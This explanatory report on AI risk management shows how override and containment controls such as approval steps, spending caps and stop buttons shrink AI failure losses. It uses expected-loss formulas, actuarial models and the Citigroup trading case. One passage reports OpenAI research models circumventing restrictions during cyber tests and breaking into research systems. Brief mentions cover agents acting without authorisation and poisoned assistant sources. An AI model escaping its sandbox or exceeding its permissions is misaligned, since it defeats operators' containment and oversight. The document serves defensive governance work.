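# How human override and containment controls limit the severity of AI failures in organisations

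## AI failures, losses and the controls between them

Human override and containment controls let an organisation stop an AI system that has begun to go wrong, or keep it within set limits. An override is a person's power to reject, change or halt what the system does. A containment control is a technical limit on how much, how fast or how far the system can act, such as a cap on what a purchasing system can spend in a day. It works whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

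Some AI systems score cases. A bank's model estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. A hospital's model estimates the probability that a brain scan shows bleeding, an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The score has no effect until a loan officer, a doctor or another piece of software acts on it. An AI agent, by contrast, plans a series of steps and carries them out through software tools. It is built around a model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, and may send email, change a customer's record or issue a payment. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet their cautionary scenarios include agents that approve payments to suppliers and agents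 that handle refunds, and it is hard to call either task low-risk.

### Failure, incident, harm and loss

A failure is a wrong output or action by an AI system, whether or not it causes harm. A loan score that is far too generous is a failure even if the loan officer ignores it. Harm is the damage that follows when a failure takes effect.

A Canadian case shows the gap between an AI failure and the resulting loss. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but no such policy existed. The failure occurred when the chatbot gave that answer, while the harm came later, once Moffatt had relied on it and the airline refused the claim. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, according to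 PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

In this report, an incident is all the wrong outputs or actions that follow from one fault, from the first until the system is halted. A thousand mistaken refunds with a single cause are one incident. Public bodies often define the term differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm, including financial and reputational harm to organisations, and calls a near miss an "AI hazard". That definition is sensible for public reporting but awkward for studying containment, because it excludes the cases in which a control works fully, for example by blocking every wrong payment that a fault produces.

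Loss severity is the size of the loss from one incident, in money or another stated unit, such as patients injured or hours of lost service. It is separate from failure probability, the chance that the system fails in a given decision or period, so a system that almost never fails can still cause a ruinous loss. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* includes scale and reversibility among its dimensions of harm, and both directly affect severity. Air Canada's loss was small because the case concerned one passenger. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device and told a developer about it. PYMNTS reports that news of the rule had spread beyond that developer to Hacker News and Reddit before the company's correction reached users.

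A loss becomes systemic when it spreads beyond one process to affect most customers, several business lines, the organisation's solvency or other organisations. An invented scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows how ordinary carelessness could allow this. A company connects an outside scheduling tool to its customer-support agent and gives the tool broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the tool, but the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only once. Because the agent is poorly separated from those that handle billing and refunds, the attacker reaches them too.

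### One incident from start to finish

Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, checks the order against the returns policy and, if the policy allows a refund, instructs the payment system to send the money. Then an engineer changes the format of the order records, and the agent starts to misread delivered goods as returned goods. Customers who ask for a refund now receive one and keep the goods.

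Testing could have caught the fault before it affected a customer. If the engineer had first run the agent on old requests with known right answers, the wrong approvals would have shown up. Such testing lowers the failure probability, but it can no longer help with this incident once the change is live and the agent is making payments.

The next opportunity to prevent harm comes when the agent proposes its first wrong refund. If refunds need approval before execution, an employee can reject the proposal, and the failure then causes no harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), a mathematical treatment of human oversight, also assumes that a failure does harm only if it reaches execution. The propagation probability is the chance that a failure, once it has occurred, takes effect and causes harm.

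A retailer with many small refunds will probably not pay someone to approve each one, so it tends to require approval only above a certain amount. In The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act*, Chandoor, who has worked in financial services for two decades, imagines an agent that may pay up to $50 without review and a user who avoids review by asking for ten refunds of $50 instead of one of $500. A faulty agent's mistakes can also escape review if each one is small, and together they can add up to a large loss. Chandoor proposes looking at the whole session when deciding whether to call in a person. A cap on total payments is a cruder control. Once the day's refunds reach the cap, the payment system refuses any more, right or wrong, even if nobody has identified the problem.

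An alarm can help people discover a failure. For instance, software can compare the number of refunds each hour with the usual number and message the duty manager when the two diverge. Without an alarm, the failure may go unnoticed until the finance team prepares its monthly accounts or a customer reports it. The alarm can shorten the time to halt, although it does not stop payments itself. The time to halt runs from the first wrong action until the system stops acting, and consists of detection, decision and shutdown.

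The manager reads the message, decides that the refunds are wrong and cuts off the agent's access to the payment system. This stops the agent, but some of the money may still be on its way out. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already passed to another system. Staff have to find out which payments are complete and which they can still stop.

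That work belongs to the recovery procedure, along with correcting the order records and asking customers to return the money or the goods. The procedure will recover only part of the loss, because some customers will have spent the refund and some will answer that the shop granted it. Those who say the shop granted it may have a legal argument. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law and technology journal, explains the doctrine of apparent authority, under which an agent that a company never authorised can bind the company if the company's own conduct led a customer reasonably to rely on that agent. Whether the doctrine would protect someone who kept both the shoes and the money probably depends on what the customer knew. The retailer should state whether its loss figure is from before or after recovery, because otherwise two firms with identical incidents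 could report very different severities.

### Overseeing a system and controlling it

Laws and company policies tend to call many of these measures "human oversight". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The term is vague, and Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to define it more precisely in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They start from the literature on company boards, in which control is the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight is watching what others do without doing it oneself. In AI, control covers operational measures that people put in place before the system runs or use while it runs. Oversight looks back at what the system did, or takes place at the level of management and policy. The retailer's cap and its stop are controls. A monthly audit of a sample of refunds is oversight, and may well uncover the fault,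 but only after the money has been paid out.

Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the boundary between control and oversight is not always clear. In their example, a human inspector works at the end of an automated production line. The inspector is part of how the system controls itself if management describes the line and the inspector as one system, but oversees the line if management describes them as two. Gaube and colleagues use "human oversight" to include stepping in while the system runs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a particular patient. They also include slower work, such as a designer watching for a gradual decline in accuracy or a compliance officer ordering the retraining of a model. Manheim and Homewood would class much of what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight as control.

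The two papers agree that watching a system prevents nothing unless somebody can act on what they see. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight can prevent failures only if the overseer has a control to use. Gaube and colleagues want the overseer to have both the understanding to recognise trouble and the causal power to do something about it, and they warn of designs that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. Readers of a policy that describes a system as "subject to human oversight" therefore need to know what the overseer can stop, and how soon.

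A reviewer cannot tell whether a measure will make failures rarer or losses smaller just from its classification as oversight or control. In Manheim and Homewood's scheme, training a chatbot to avoid unacceptable answers counts as control, and it makes failures rarer. A bank that discovers and reverses a fraudulent transfer is practising oversight, which reduces the loss.

### A person's override and an automatic limit

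According to Manheim and Homewood, control depends either on limits set in advance or on a person's judgement at the moment of action. The choice between them matters a good deal once a failure is under way.

An automatic limit works at any hour without anyone's attention, and it can keep up with the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injection in a car, which runs too fast for any human to supervise, so engineers build the limits in. But somebody has to know beforehand what to forbid. A cap on refunds applies to proper and mistaken refunds alike, so a retailer that sets it low will turn away customers with good claims in the rush after Christmas, while under a high cap a fault can run for some time before reaching the limit.

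Limits can also fail. During cyber security tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions that should have prevented them from going online. OpenAI has acknowledged that they broke into some of its own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gulf News adds that these were research models with reduced safeguards and that, according to OpenAI, the episode did not affect customer data.

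A person can tell the Christmas rush from a fault, but an override works only if that person notices the problem, understands it, and has the authority and time to act. Manheim and Homewood describe arrangements in which someone's only job is to approve the computer's decisions, in a process that wasn't designed to handle a refusal. A person in that position has very little ability to override the system.

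Limits can also depend on people. A hard limit blocks an action, but a soft limit warns users and lets them continue, so it protects the organisation only as far as they heed the warning.

Many systems combine set operating limits with human monitoring. Automatic flight guidance is limited to set ranges of altitude, speed and weather, and medical infusion pumps to set ranges of dose and flow, while people monitor both. Manheim and Homewood note that failures still get through, for example because of miscommunication or because staff who see too many alerts stop responding to them. After several cases of AI models taking unauthorised actions, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations in August 2026 to combine human oversight of agents with tight access controls and sandboxes (closed environments with restricted outside connections), according to Infosecurity Magazine's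 *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

### Who reviews the controls

A governance review is an assessment of an organisation's AI controls by its board, risk function, auditor, supervisor or insurer. These reviewers may all look at the same control, such as a refund cap, but have different decisions to make.

The board decides whether the organisation should run the system at all and how large a loss it will bear. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports earlier NCSC advice that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, and the board can use this as a minimum test. The risk function, the staff who assess dangers to the business, turns the board's tolerance into specific limits and decides whether a given system may go live under them. An auditor checks whether the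 controls work as management describes, so that the board knows how far it can rely on them.

Supervisors and insurers assess a firm's AI systems from outside the firm. Supervisors, the bodies that regulate the firm, decide whether to demand changes. FINRA, which regulates securities brokers in the United States, warned firms in its 2026 oversight report to develop procedures for AI agents that may act beyond what the user intended. Insurers decide whether to cover a system, at what price and up to what amount. According to PYMNTS, Lloyd's of London launched one such product in May 2025 through a startup called Armilla, covering claims by customers or third parties harmed by an underperforming AI product.

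In September 2026 the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Gulf for IBM. Four in five said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the previous year, and 40% of those organisations had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* rightly cautions that organisations may have fixed problems without changing their policy, and that IBM sells services in this field. The survey also used "incident" broadly, to include data exposure and security breaches, and did not measure whether the organisations' controls kept any loss small.

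Whether a control limits the severity of a failure is harder to establish than whether the control exists. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a company has a policy, a responsible manager and a stop button. Manheim and Homewood argue that pointing to a human in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful supervision, and that the organisation has to make a case that its methods are sufficient for the risk. For override and containment, that case has to show whether the controls change how far a failure spreads once it is under way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that they can. According to its conceptual formula, which multiplies such factors together, an organisation may substantially reduce expected harm without changing the probability of failure, by narrowing what a system may change without a human and adding points at which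 someone can catch the error. Because the formula is only conceptual, it does not establish how well a particular cap or stop button will perform.

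## Deciding whether a control makes losses rarer or smaller

A retailer with money for one more control on its AI refund agent could spend it on testing, on staff to approve refunds or on a faster way to shut the agent down. Each might save the same amount in an average year, but some would make losses rarer and others would make them smaller. That difference affects how bad the retailer's worst years can be.

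### The three terms of expected loss

Srivastava and Sah's *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, which appeared in February 2026, offers a formula for separating these effects:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E(S | H)

The result is the average loss per decision, including the many decisions that lose nothing. P(F) is the failure probability. The vertical bar means "given", so P(H | F, A), the propagation probability, is the chance of harm, H, given that a failure has occurred and the system runs at automation level A. E(S | H) is the average size of the loss, S, when harm occurs.

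A runs from 0 to 1. Srivastava and Sah build it from three scores: who decides (0 for a person, 0.5 for a person approving the system's proposals, 1 for the system alone), how hard it is to override the system, and how long failures take to detect. They take the highest score as A because one weak point can be enough to let a failure through. Oddly, this means that an agent that pays refunds without approval has an A of 1 however good its alarm and stop button are, because it scores 1 for decision authority. They mention averaging or multiplying the scores as alternatives, and want the choice tested on data.

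The formula's two main assumptions are that harm comes only from failures that take effect, and that the probability of failure does not depend on the level of automation. The first leaves out harm from people who misuse a system and from systems that work as intended, such as an agent that applies an unfair refund policy. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a later framework for evaluating AI systems in use, has a separate calculation for each of these harms.

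The propagation probability is hard to observe directly, but Srivastava and Sah prove that it equals the chance that a failed output is executed, which is easier to measure, if harm requires execution and always follows it. This is because the chance of harm after a failure is the chance of execution multiplied by the chance of harm given execution, and they assume the latter is 1. A retailer could therefore estimate the propagation probability by feeding 200 refunds that it knows to be wrong through a test copy of its payment process. If 30 go through, the estimate is about 15%.

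A borrower who got a loan by mistake may repay it in full, so a wrong approval that goes through does not always cause a loss. If 85% of wrong approvals go through but only 40% of those loans go bad, the propagation probability is 34%. The 85% execution rate is best read as an upper limit on that probability.

### A bank with and without human review

In Srivastava and Sah's worked example, a bank uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails in 3% of them because of bad data, a badly specified model or an unusual case. A failure that does harm costs $50,000 on average in fines, legal costs and lost reputation. With minimal human oversight, 85% of failures take effect, and the expected loss per decision is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275. If people instead review every approval above $10,000 and catch 85% of failures, the other 15% take effect, and the expected loss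 per decision is 0.03 × 0.15 × $50,000 = $225.

Over a month, the expected loss falls from $1,275,000 to $225,000 and the expected number of harmful failures from 25.5 to 4.5. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the bank is $950,000 better off.

The figures are invented, and nearly all of the saving comes from assuming that reviewers catch 85% of failures. If they caught 40%, the expected loss would be $900 per decision, and the monthly gain after paying the reviewers would be $275,000.

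The example also assumes that the average loss is $50,000 with or without review, which is doubtful. Reviewers who see only approvals above $10,000 will miss every failure on a smaller loan, so review will change the mix of losses that remain. Srivastava allows for this in a later comparison, also with invented numbers. An agent fails in 4% of sessions, 80% of the failures do harm, and the average harm is 60 units of currency, so the expected loss is 1.92 per session. Adding an independent limit check cuts the share of failures that do harm to 1%. The average harm rises to 70, because the harms that remain are the larger ones, but the expected loss drops to 0.028. A manager who tracked only the average size of losses would conclude that the check had increased the harm. It is safer to compare total losses, or the same fault with and without the control.

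### Counting by decision or by incident

Srivastava and Sah treat override and the speed of detection and stopping as parts of the propagation probability, and hold severity fixed while automation changes. Most people would say that a quick stop makes a loss smaller, and Srivastava and Sah partly agree. They note that an agent's failures can compound over several actions before anyone detects them, which raises severity as well as propagation, and they list the link between severity and automation as an open question.

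Most of the difficulty goes away once we choose whether to measure per incident or per decision. Suppose the retailer's agent develops a fault and wrongly issues fifty $200 refunds a minute. If staff halt it after 40 minutes, it has issued 2,000 wrong refunds and lost $400,000. Halting it after 4 minutes limits this to 200 refunds and $40,000. There is one incident either way, so severity per incident falls by 90%. Severity per decision stays the same because each wrong refund still loses $200, but fewer failures take effect. Of the 2,000 wrong refunds that the fault would have produced in 40 minutes, 200 go through, so the propagation probability falls from 1 to 0.1.

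When failures are counted by decision, the total depends on how the stop works. If the agent keeps approving refunds and the payment system refuses them, the later approvals still count as failures, although they did not take effect. If the stop switches the agent off, the later approvals never happen and the records will show fewer failures, though the retailer saves $360,000 in both cases.

Actuaries face the same choice. *Aggregate Loss Models*, a chapter in an open textbook, describes two ways to model an insurer's yearly losses: adding up the losses on a fixed number of contracts, most of which may have none, or adding up an uncertain number of actual losses. An exercise in *Aggregate Loss Guided Tutorials* shows how a single change can be treated as making losses either rarer or smaller. A policyholder has an average of ten losses a year, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to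 10, and pays the first 4 of every loss. The insurer can count ten losses with an average payment of 1.8, or six payments with an average of 3. Either way, it expects to pay 18 a year.

The incident is usually the better unit for containment, because a stop or a cap acts on the whole run of wrong actions. A board deciding how much it can afford to lose also needs to know what one fault could cost. Counting by decision suits controls that act on one case at a time, such as a loan officer's approval.

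An approval step can make losses rarer or smaller, depending on how many errors a fault produces. If a fault produces a single bad loan, reviewers who catch 85% of errors cut the chance of any loss to 15%. If it produces ten wrong refunds and reviewers judge each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is still 80%. With 2,000 wrong refunds, some loss is practically certain, but the expected total is 85% lower. Real reviewers are unlikely to judge each case independently. A reviewer may notice a run of odd refunds and stop the rest, or misunderstand the fault and approve them all.

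Srivastava also breaks monitoring into three chances: that someone or something detects the failure, that a response then comes in time, and that the response contains the failure. With invented ranges of 70–90% for the first and 60–80% for each of the others, monitoring contains between 25% and 58% of failures. If no response comes in time, it contains none, however good the detection. The calculation assumes that a contained failure does no harm. That is true of a single payment blocked before it leaves, but not of a run of refunds that staff stop after the first $40,000, where the loss is partial. Such cases require an estimate of severity per incident.

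### Whether high automation favours spending on oversight

Srivastava and Sah also argue that when the propagation probability is high, the return on reducing it is proportionally higher, so organisations should move money from validating the model to controlling its deployment. They add that organisations currently tend to spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight.

Their formula does not support the first step. In the bank without review, cutting the failure rate by one percentage point, from 3% to 2%, saves 0.01 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $425 per decision. In the bank with review, the same cut saves only $75, because the reviewers would have caught most of those failures. Preventing failures therefore saves more when the propagation probability is high. Cutting the propagation probability by one percentage point saves 0.03 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $15, whether it starts at 85%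 or 15%.

This does not make testing the better use of money, since a percentage point off the failure rate may cost far more than a point off the propagation probability. Comparing proportional cuts is fairer because the terms multiply, so halving either one halves the expected loss. Srivastava and Sah's condition for dividing a fixed budget also compares proportional cuts. At the best division, the last dollar spent on testing reduces the failure rate by the same percentage as the last dollar spent on oversight reduces the propagation probability. Severity appears on both sides of their equation and cancels out, so high stakes are a good reason to spend more on controls overall but do not favour oversight over testing.

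The case for oversight also assumes that the bank has already tested its model thoroughly. Suppose another $100,000 a month of testing would only reduce the failure rate from 3% to 2.7%. Spending that money on reviewers, who cut the propagation probability from 85% to 15%, is then clearly better. But if the bank had barely tested its model, the same spending on testing might cut the failure rate from 3% to 0.3%. The expected loss would then be about $128 per decision, compared with $225 with review.

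Many organisations may be in the first position, particularly those that bought a well-tested model and hurriedly connected it to their payment system. Srivastava and Sah give no spending data to show how common this is. In their calculation for Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012, better testing reduces the expected loss more than better oversight does.

### Whether a stop can weaken testing

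The assumption that failure probability does not depend on automation may also be wrong. Srivastava and Sah consider it plausible where one team builds and validates the model and another decides how to deploy it, but they accept that it does not always hold. A firm may test a highly automated system more thoroughly, or the system may meet more unusual cases because it handles more decisions. Automation may also discourage testing.

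Trust in a stop control could also make people less careful. An engineer who knows that a colleague can halt the refund agent within four minutes may release a change after one day of tests instead of five. In insurance, economists call this moral hazard. People who no longer bear the full cost of an accident take less care to avoid it.

The strength of the effect among teams that run AI systems is uncertain, but it is easy to calculate how strong it would have to be to cancel a control's benefit. In the bank example, the failure rate would have to rise from 3% to 17% to cancel the benefit of review, and the bank would very likely notice. A much smaller rise would cancel the benefit of a weak control. If review lowered the propagation probability only from 85% to 70%, a rise in the failure rate from 3% to about 3.6% would be enough.

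Srivastava drops the assumption in *R-BED* and lets all three terms depend on the whole configuration, meaning the model and its prompts, tools, permissions, data and controls. An organisation that adds a stop or an approval step therefore has reason to remeasure the failure rate rather than reuse the earlier figure.

### Why the distinction matters in a bad year

Expected loss is an average, so it does not show how far losses in a bad year can exceed it. To estimate that, actuaries model the number and size of losses separately. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, their number follows a Poisson distribution. *Aggregate Loss Models* shows that the mean annual loss is then λE(X), where X is the loss from one incident, and the variance is λE(X²). The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how widely annual losses spread around the mean. Because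 the variance formula squares X but not λ, a percentage change in the size of losses affects the spread more than the same percentage change in their number.

For example, an organisation might average four incidents a year that each cost $100,000. One control would halve the number of incidents, and another would halve the cost of each one. The last column of the table gives the average loss in the worst 5% of years, a common measure of tail loss.

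| | Mean annual loss | Standard deviation | Chance of a year with no loss | Chance of losing $400,000 or more | Average of worst 5% of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new control | $400,000 | $200,000 | 2% | 57% | $867,000 |
| Half as many incidents | $200,000 | about $141,000 | 14% | 14% | $545,000 |
| Incidents half the size | $200,000 | $100,000 | 2% | 5% | $434,000 |

Both controls reduce the mean loss to $200,000. Halving the number of incidents gives the organisation more years without any loss, while halving their size makes a very bad year less likely. A firm with large reserves might not care which it gets, but one that could not survive a $400,000 loss should prefer smaller incidents.

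Economists make the same distinction, calling spending that lowers the chance of a loss self-protection and spending that lowers its size self-insurance. A drawback of self-protection for a cautious firm is that, if the incident happens anyway, the firm bears the full loss on top of what it spent on prevention.

The gap widens when a few incidents are much larger than the rest. Suppose that nine incidents in ten cost $20,000 and the tenth costs $820,000. The mean is still $100,000 per incident, but the standard deviation of the annual loss rises to $520,000. Halving the number of incidents reduces the standard deviation to about $368,000. A hard limit that stops any incident at $200,000 reduces it to about $132,000 and lowers the mean annual loss to $152,000.

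These figures depend on incidents being independent. Two agents that run on the same model may fail in the same week, and then bad years are worse than the Poisson formula predicts. Halving every loss would still halve the standard deviation, however much incidents cluster, but a control that relies on people may not halve every loss during a cluster. Srivastava warns that monitoring can lower the expected loss but not the loss in a severe scenario, if a burst of failures with a common cause overwhelms the people responding. *R-BED* therefore calls for at least one severe scenario for any system with authority to act at scale.

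Insurers need separate estimates of how often losses occur and how large they are. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a premium formula that starts from severity, probability and the amount of use. To estimate probability, they suggest running the system on realistic tasks and counting how often it fails. Estimating severity calls for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the system and see how much damage they can make it do. If an agent refuses to carry out unauthorised transactions even under sustained attack, the insurer has some reason to expect a smaller worst case. A good score on ordinary tasks does not support that expectation, because it mostly reflects how often the agent errs.

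The X in the formula is hard to estimate for AI agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to insure them, bases its severities on scenarios because no systematic record of insurance claims for agents exists yet. It uses losses from cyber attacks and software failures only to check the scale. An organisation doing this calculation for its own agents will probably also have to assume a range for X and check whether it would choose the same control at both ends.

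### How safety engineers draw the line

Safety engineers were sorting controls this way long before AI agents became a concern. In a bow-tie diagram, they put an unwanted event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left prevent the event, and barriers on the right limit its consequences. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* gives the example of structural damage to a ship from a fire or explosion in its magazine. The causes include ignition sources and a build-up of heat, and the consequences range from injuries to the loss of the ship. Removing ignition sources is a barrier on the left.

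A barrier's place in the diagram depends on the event at the centre. If that event is "the agent approves a wrong refund", a human check made before payment belongs on the right, because the failure has already occurred. If it is "the retailer pays a wrong refund", the same check belongs on the left and counts as prevention. Fiorentini and Marmo warn in *Sound Barriers Management in Process Safety* that without a proper reference people can easily misuse the method and confuse the roles of its components. Two departments that put different events at the centre could report the same check as two different kinds of control.

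In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and what would follow. In the traditional version, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has used the method in a study of automated lane centring. The scores loosely match the three terms of expected loss, although they are rankings, not measurements. Their product can also hide whether a failure is frequent or severe. A failure with a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 2 gets the same result as one with a severity of 2 and an occurrence of 10, if both are equally hard to detect. Srivastava rules out multiplying rankings in this way.

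ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, handles human intervention more explicitly. Engineers first identify hazardous events, which Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* describes as combinations of a hazard and a driving situation. They then rate each event for severity, exposure (how much of the time the vehicle is in that situation) and controllability (how likely a typical driver is to prevent the injury). The three ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be, from level A, the lowest, to level D. The Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, considers it a strength that the standard separates this risk level from component failure rates.

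Controllability is similar to the propagation probability, and it can change the required safety level considerably. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* shows that an event with the highest severity and exposure needs level B if drivers can easily control it and level D if they can hardly control it. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work?* reports that the standard always assumes the worst controllability rating when there is no active driver. By the same reasoning, a bank that removes its loan reviewers should demand more of the model, because it can no longer count on a person to catch the errors.

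### Sorting common controls

Srivastava describes a deployment control as a mechanism outside the model's own judgement that limits what the system can do, how far an effect spreads, or how long it takes to notice and stop harm. This covers several kinds of control, and *R-BED* acknowledges that a control that lowers the propagation probability can also limit severity.

The table below sorts common controls by the term they change. The unit is the incident, so propagation probability is the chance that an incident does any harm, and severity is the total loss from that incident. The entries are based on how each control is meant to work, and assume that it does. Some controls change two terms. For instance, narrow permissions give an agent fewer tasks to get wrong and fewer systems to damage. The table includes insurance because organisations often list it as a control, but it only moves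 the loss to someone else, and *R-BED* does not count this as a reduction in harm.

| Control | Term it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Failure probability | Finds faults before the system handles real cases |
| Narrow permissions | Failure probability and severity | Leaves fewer tasks to get wrong and fewer systems within reach |
| Release to a small share of customers first | Severity, and failure probability in later stages | Exposes few customers to a new fault and gives staff a chance to fix it before wider release |
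| Human approval before each action | Propagation probability, and severity if the fault repeats | Can block a single error completely, or thin out a long run of them |
| Hard limit on the size of one action | Propagation probability and severity | Blocks oversized actions, but lets through any number of smaller ones |
| Soft limit on the size of one action | The same two terms, if users heed the warning | Leaves the decision with the user |
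| Cap on the total over a day or other period | Severity | Ends the loss at a set amount, even if nobody has noticed the fault |
| Alarm | None by itself; severity when joined to a stop | Shortens the time before someone can act |
| Stop button or automatic shutdown | Severity | Cuts short the run of wrong actions |
| Reversing payments and correcting records | Severity after recovery | Recovers part of the loss once the system has stopped |
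| Insurance | None | Moves some or all of the financial loss to the insurer |

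## Working out how far a failure can spread, and capping it

To cap its losses from an AI system, an organisation first needs to work out how much the system could lose before anyone reacts. That estimate is better based on what the system is able to do than on its past losses, because a system with loose limits may not have gone badly wrong yet.

### Mapping the exposure

Working out how far a failure can spread starts with listing every action that the system's logins and permissions allow, including those it never uses. Even if the retailer's agent only ever issues refunds, a fault or an attacker could make it grant store credit if its login allows that. Banks count part of a customer's unused credit line as exposure, because customers in difficulty tend to draw on it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an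 agent's unused permissions, with a factor that converts them into the exposure they would create under attack.

The next step is to find the system's maximum rate. Its usual rate can mislead, since a fault may remove whatever kept it slow. In May 2021, trading software at Citigroup's London investment firm began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single share. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large UK banks and investment firms, records that staff stopped the software 18 minutes after the exchange noticed. By then it had generated more than a million orders.

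The map should also include everything that acts on the system's output without a person in between. When the refund agent misreads delivered shoes as returned, the payment system sends the money. The stock system may put the shoes back on sale, and the website may sell a pair the retailer doesn't have. Finally, the map should list what the agent shares with other systems, such as a model, a database or a login, because a fault in any of these can affect all the systems that share it at once.

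The retailer can now estimate the most it could lose before the system stops. It multiplies the maximum number of actions a minute by the largest possible loss per action and by the number of minutes needed to stop the system. If the payment system accepts up to 200 refunds a minute, the agent may pay up to $500 per refund without approval, and staff need 40 minutes to stop the agent, the retailer could lose 200 × $500 × 40 = $4 million. That is ten times the cost of the 40-minute fault in the earlier example.

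If nobody watches the agent for ten hours overnight, the same calculation gives a loss of $60 million. But if the payment system refunds each order only once and refuses refunds on orders more than 90 days old, total refunds cannot exceed the value of the last 90 days' orders. If those orders total $6 million, the retailer's exposure is $6 million, plus any knock-on costs such as compensation for the missing shoes.

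These figures are deliberately pessimistic and don't estimate how likely such a loss is, but they show which limits would help. Lowering the approval threshold from $500 to $250 would halve the daytime exposure to $2 million but leave the overnight figure at $6 million, because the agent would still have time to refund every order. A cap of $100,000 a day would reduce both to that amount.

### Why a local fault travels

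In the 1980s, the sociologist Charles Perrow attributed accidents in high-risk technologies to two properties of the systems involved, complexity and tight coupling. The parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly and automatically from the last, which leaves people little chance to intervene.

The retailer's refund process is tightly coupled if the agent's approval releases the money at once. If a clerk instead sends the approved refunds together at five o'clock, customers wait a few hours longer for their money, but the same fault can run all afternoon without costing anything, provided the clerk notices that the total is odd.

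*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which counts organisational failure among the routes to catastrophe, draws on Perrow but cautions that anyone applying his idea to a particular AI system has to identify the interactions involved. The caution is fair, because knowing that the stock system reads the agent's output every minute helps a company place a cap in a way that describing its systems as complex and tightly coupled does not.

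AI can also link systems that have no physical connection. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical electricity operator whose AI assistant draws on engineering manuals and suppliers' advice. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an employee under time pressure accepts it. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, which delays containment. Its proposed remedies include mapping such dependencies and restricting the system's authority, its connections and how far its effects can spread.

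### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at the same Citigroup firm meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had separate boxes for the basket's value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. That created instructions to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks.

A person made the error, and the trading algorithm that carried out part of the order was not modern AI. It split each order into small pieces and scheduled them by the share's past trading volumes. The case is useful because two regulators reconstructed how each limit performed, and a limit on order size works the same way whether a person or an AI agent sends the order.

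The trader did check the basket's value, but the system had no price for the index that morning and used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which the trader took for the intended $58 million. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that other fields on the screen displayed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible. The PRA counted 65 warnings from hard limits and the rest from soft limits. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling through the list. One of the soft limits applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. Its warning was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, saying only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "Wave notional" is the total value of the basket. A final box showed a total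 of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

The hard limits applied to each stock separately. They blocked any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. A $2 billion limit on each of 349 orders would allow a basket of up to $698 billion.

The London desk had no hard limit on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the entire basket. This assumes that the hard limit could have calculated the total that morning, when the soft limit could not. A cap on value should block any order whose value it cannot calculate.

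### What each control contributed

The FCA's figures account for the whole basket:

| Part of the basket | Value | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked before reaching the trading system | $248 billion | Hard limits on single orders |
| Not accepted by the trading system | $7 billion | Missing data and markets closed for a holiday |
| Suspended during trading | $163 billion | Automatic limits in the trading system |
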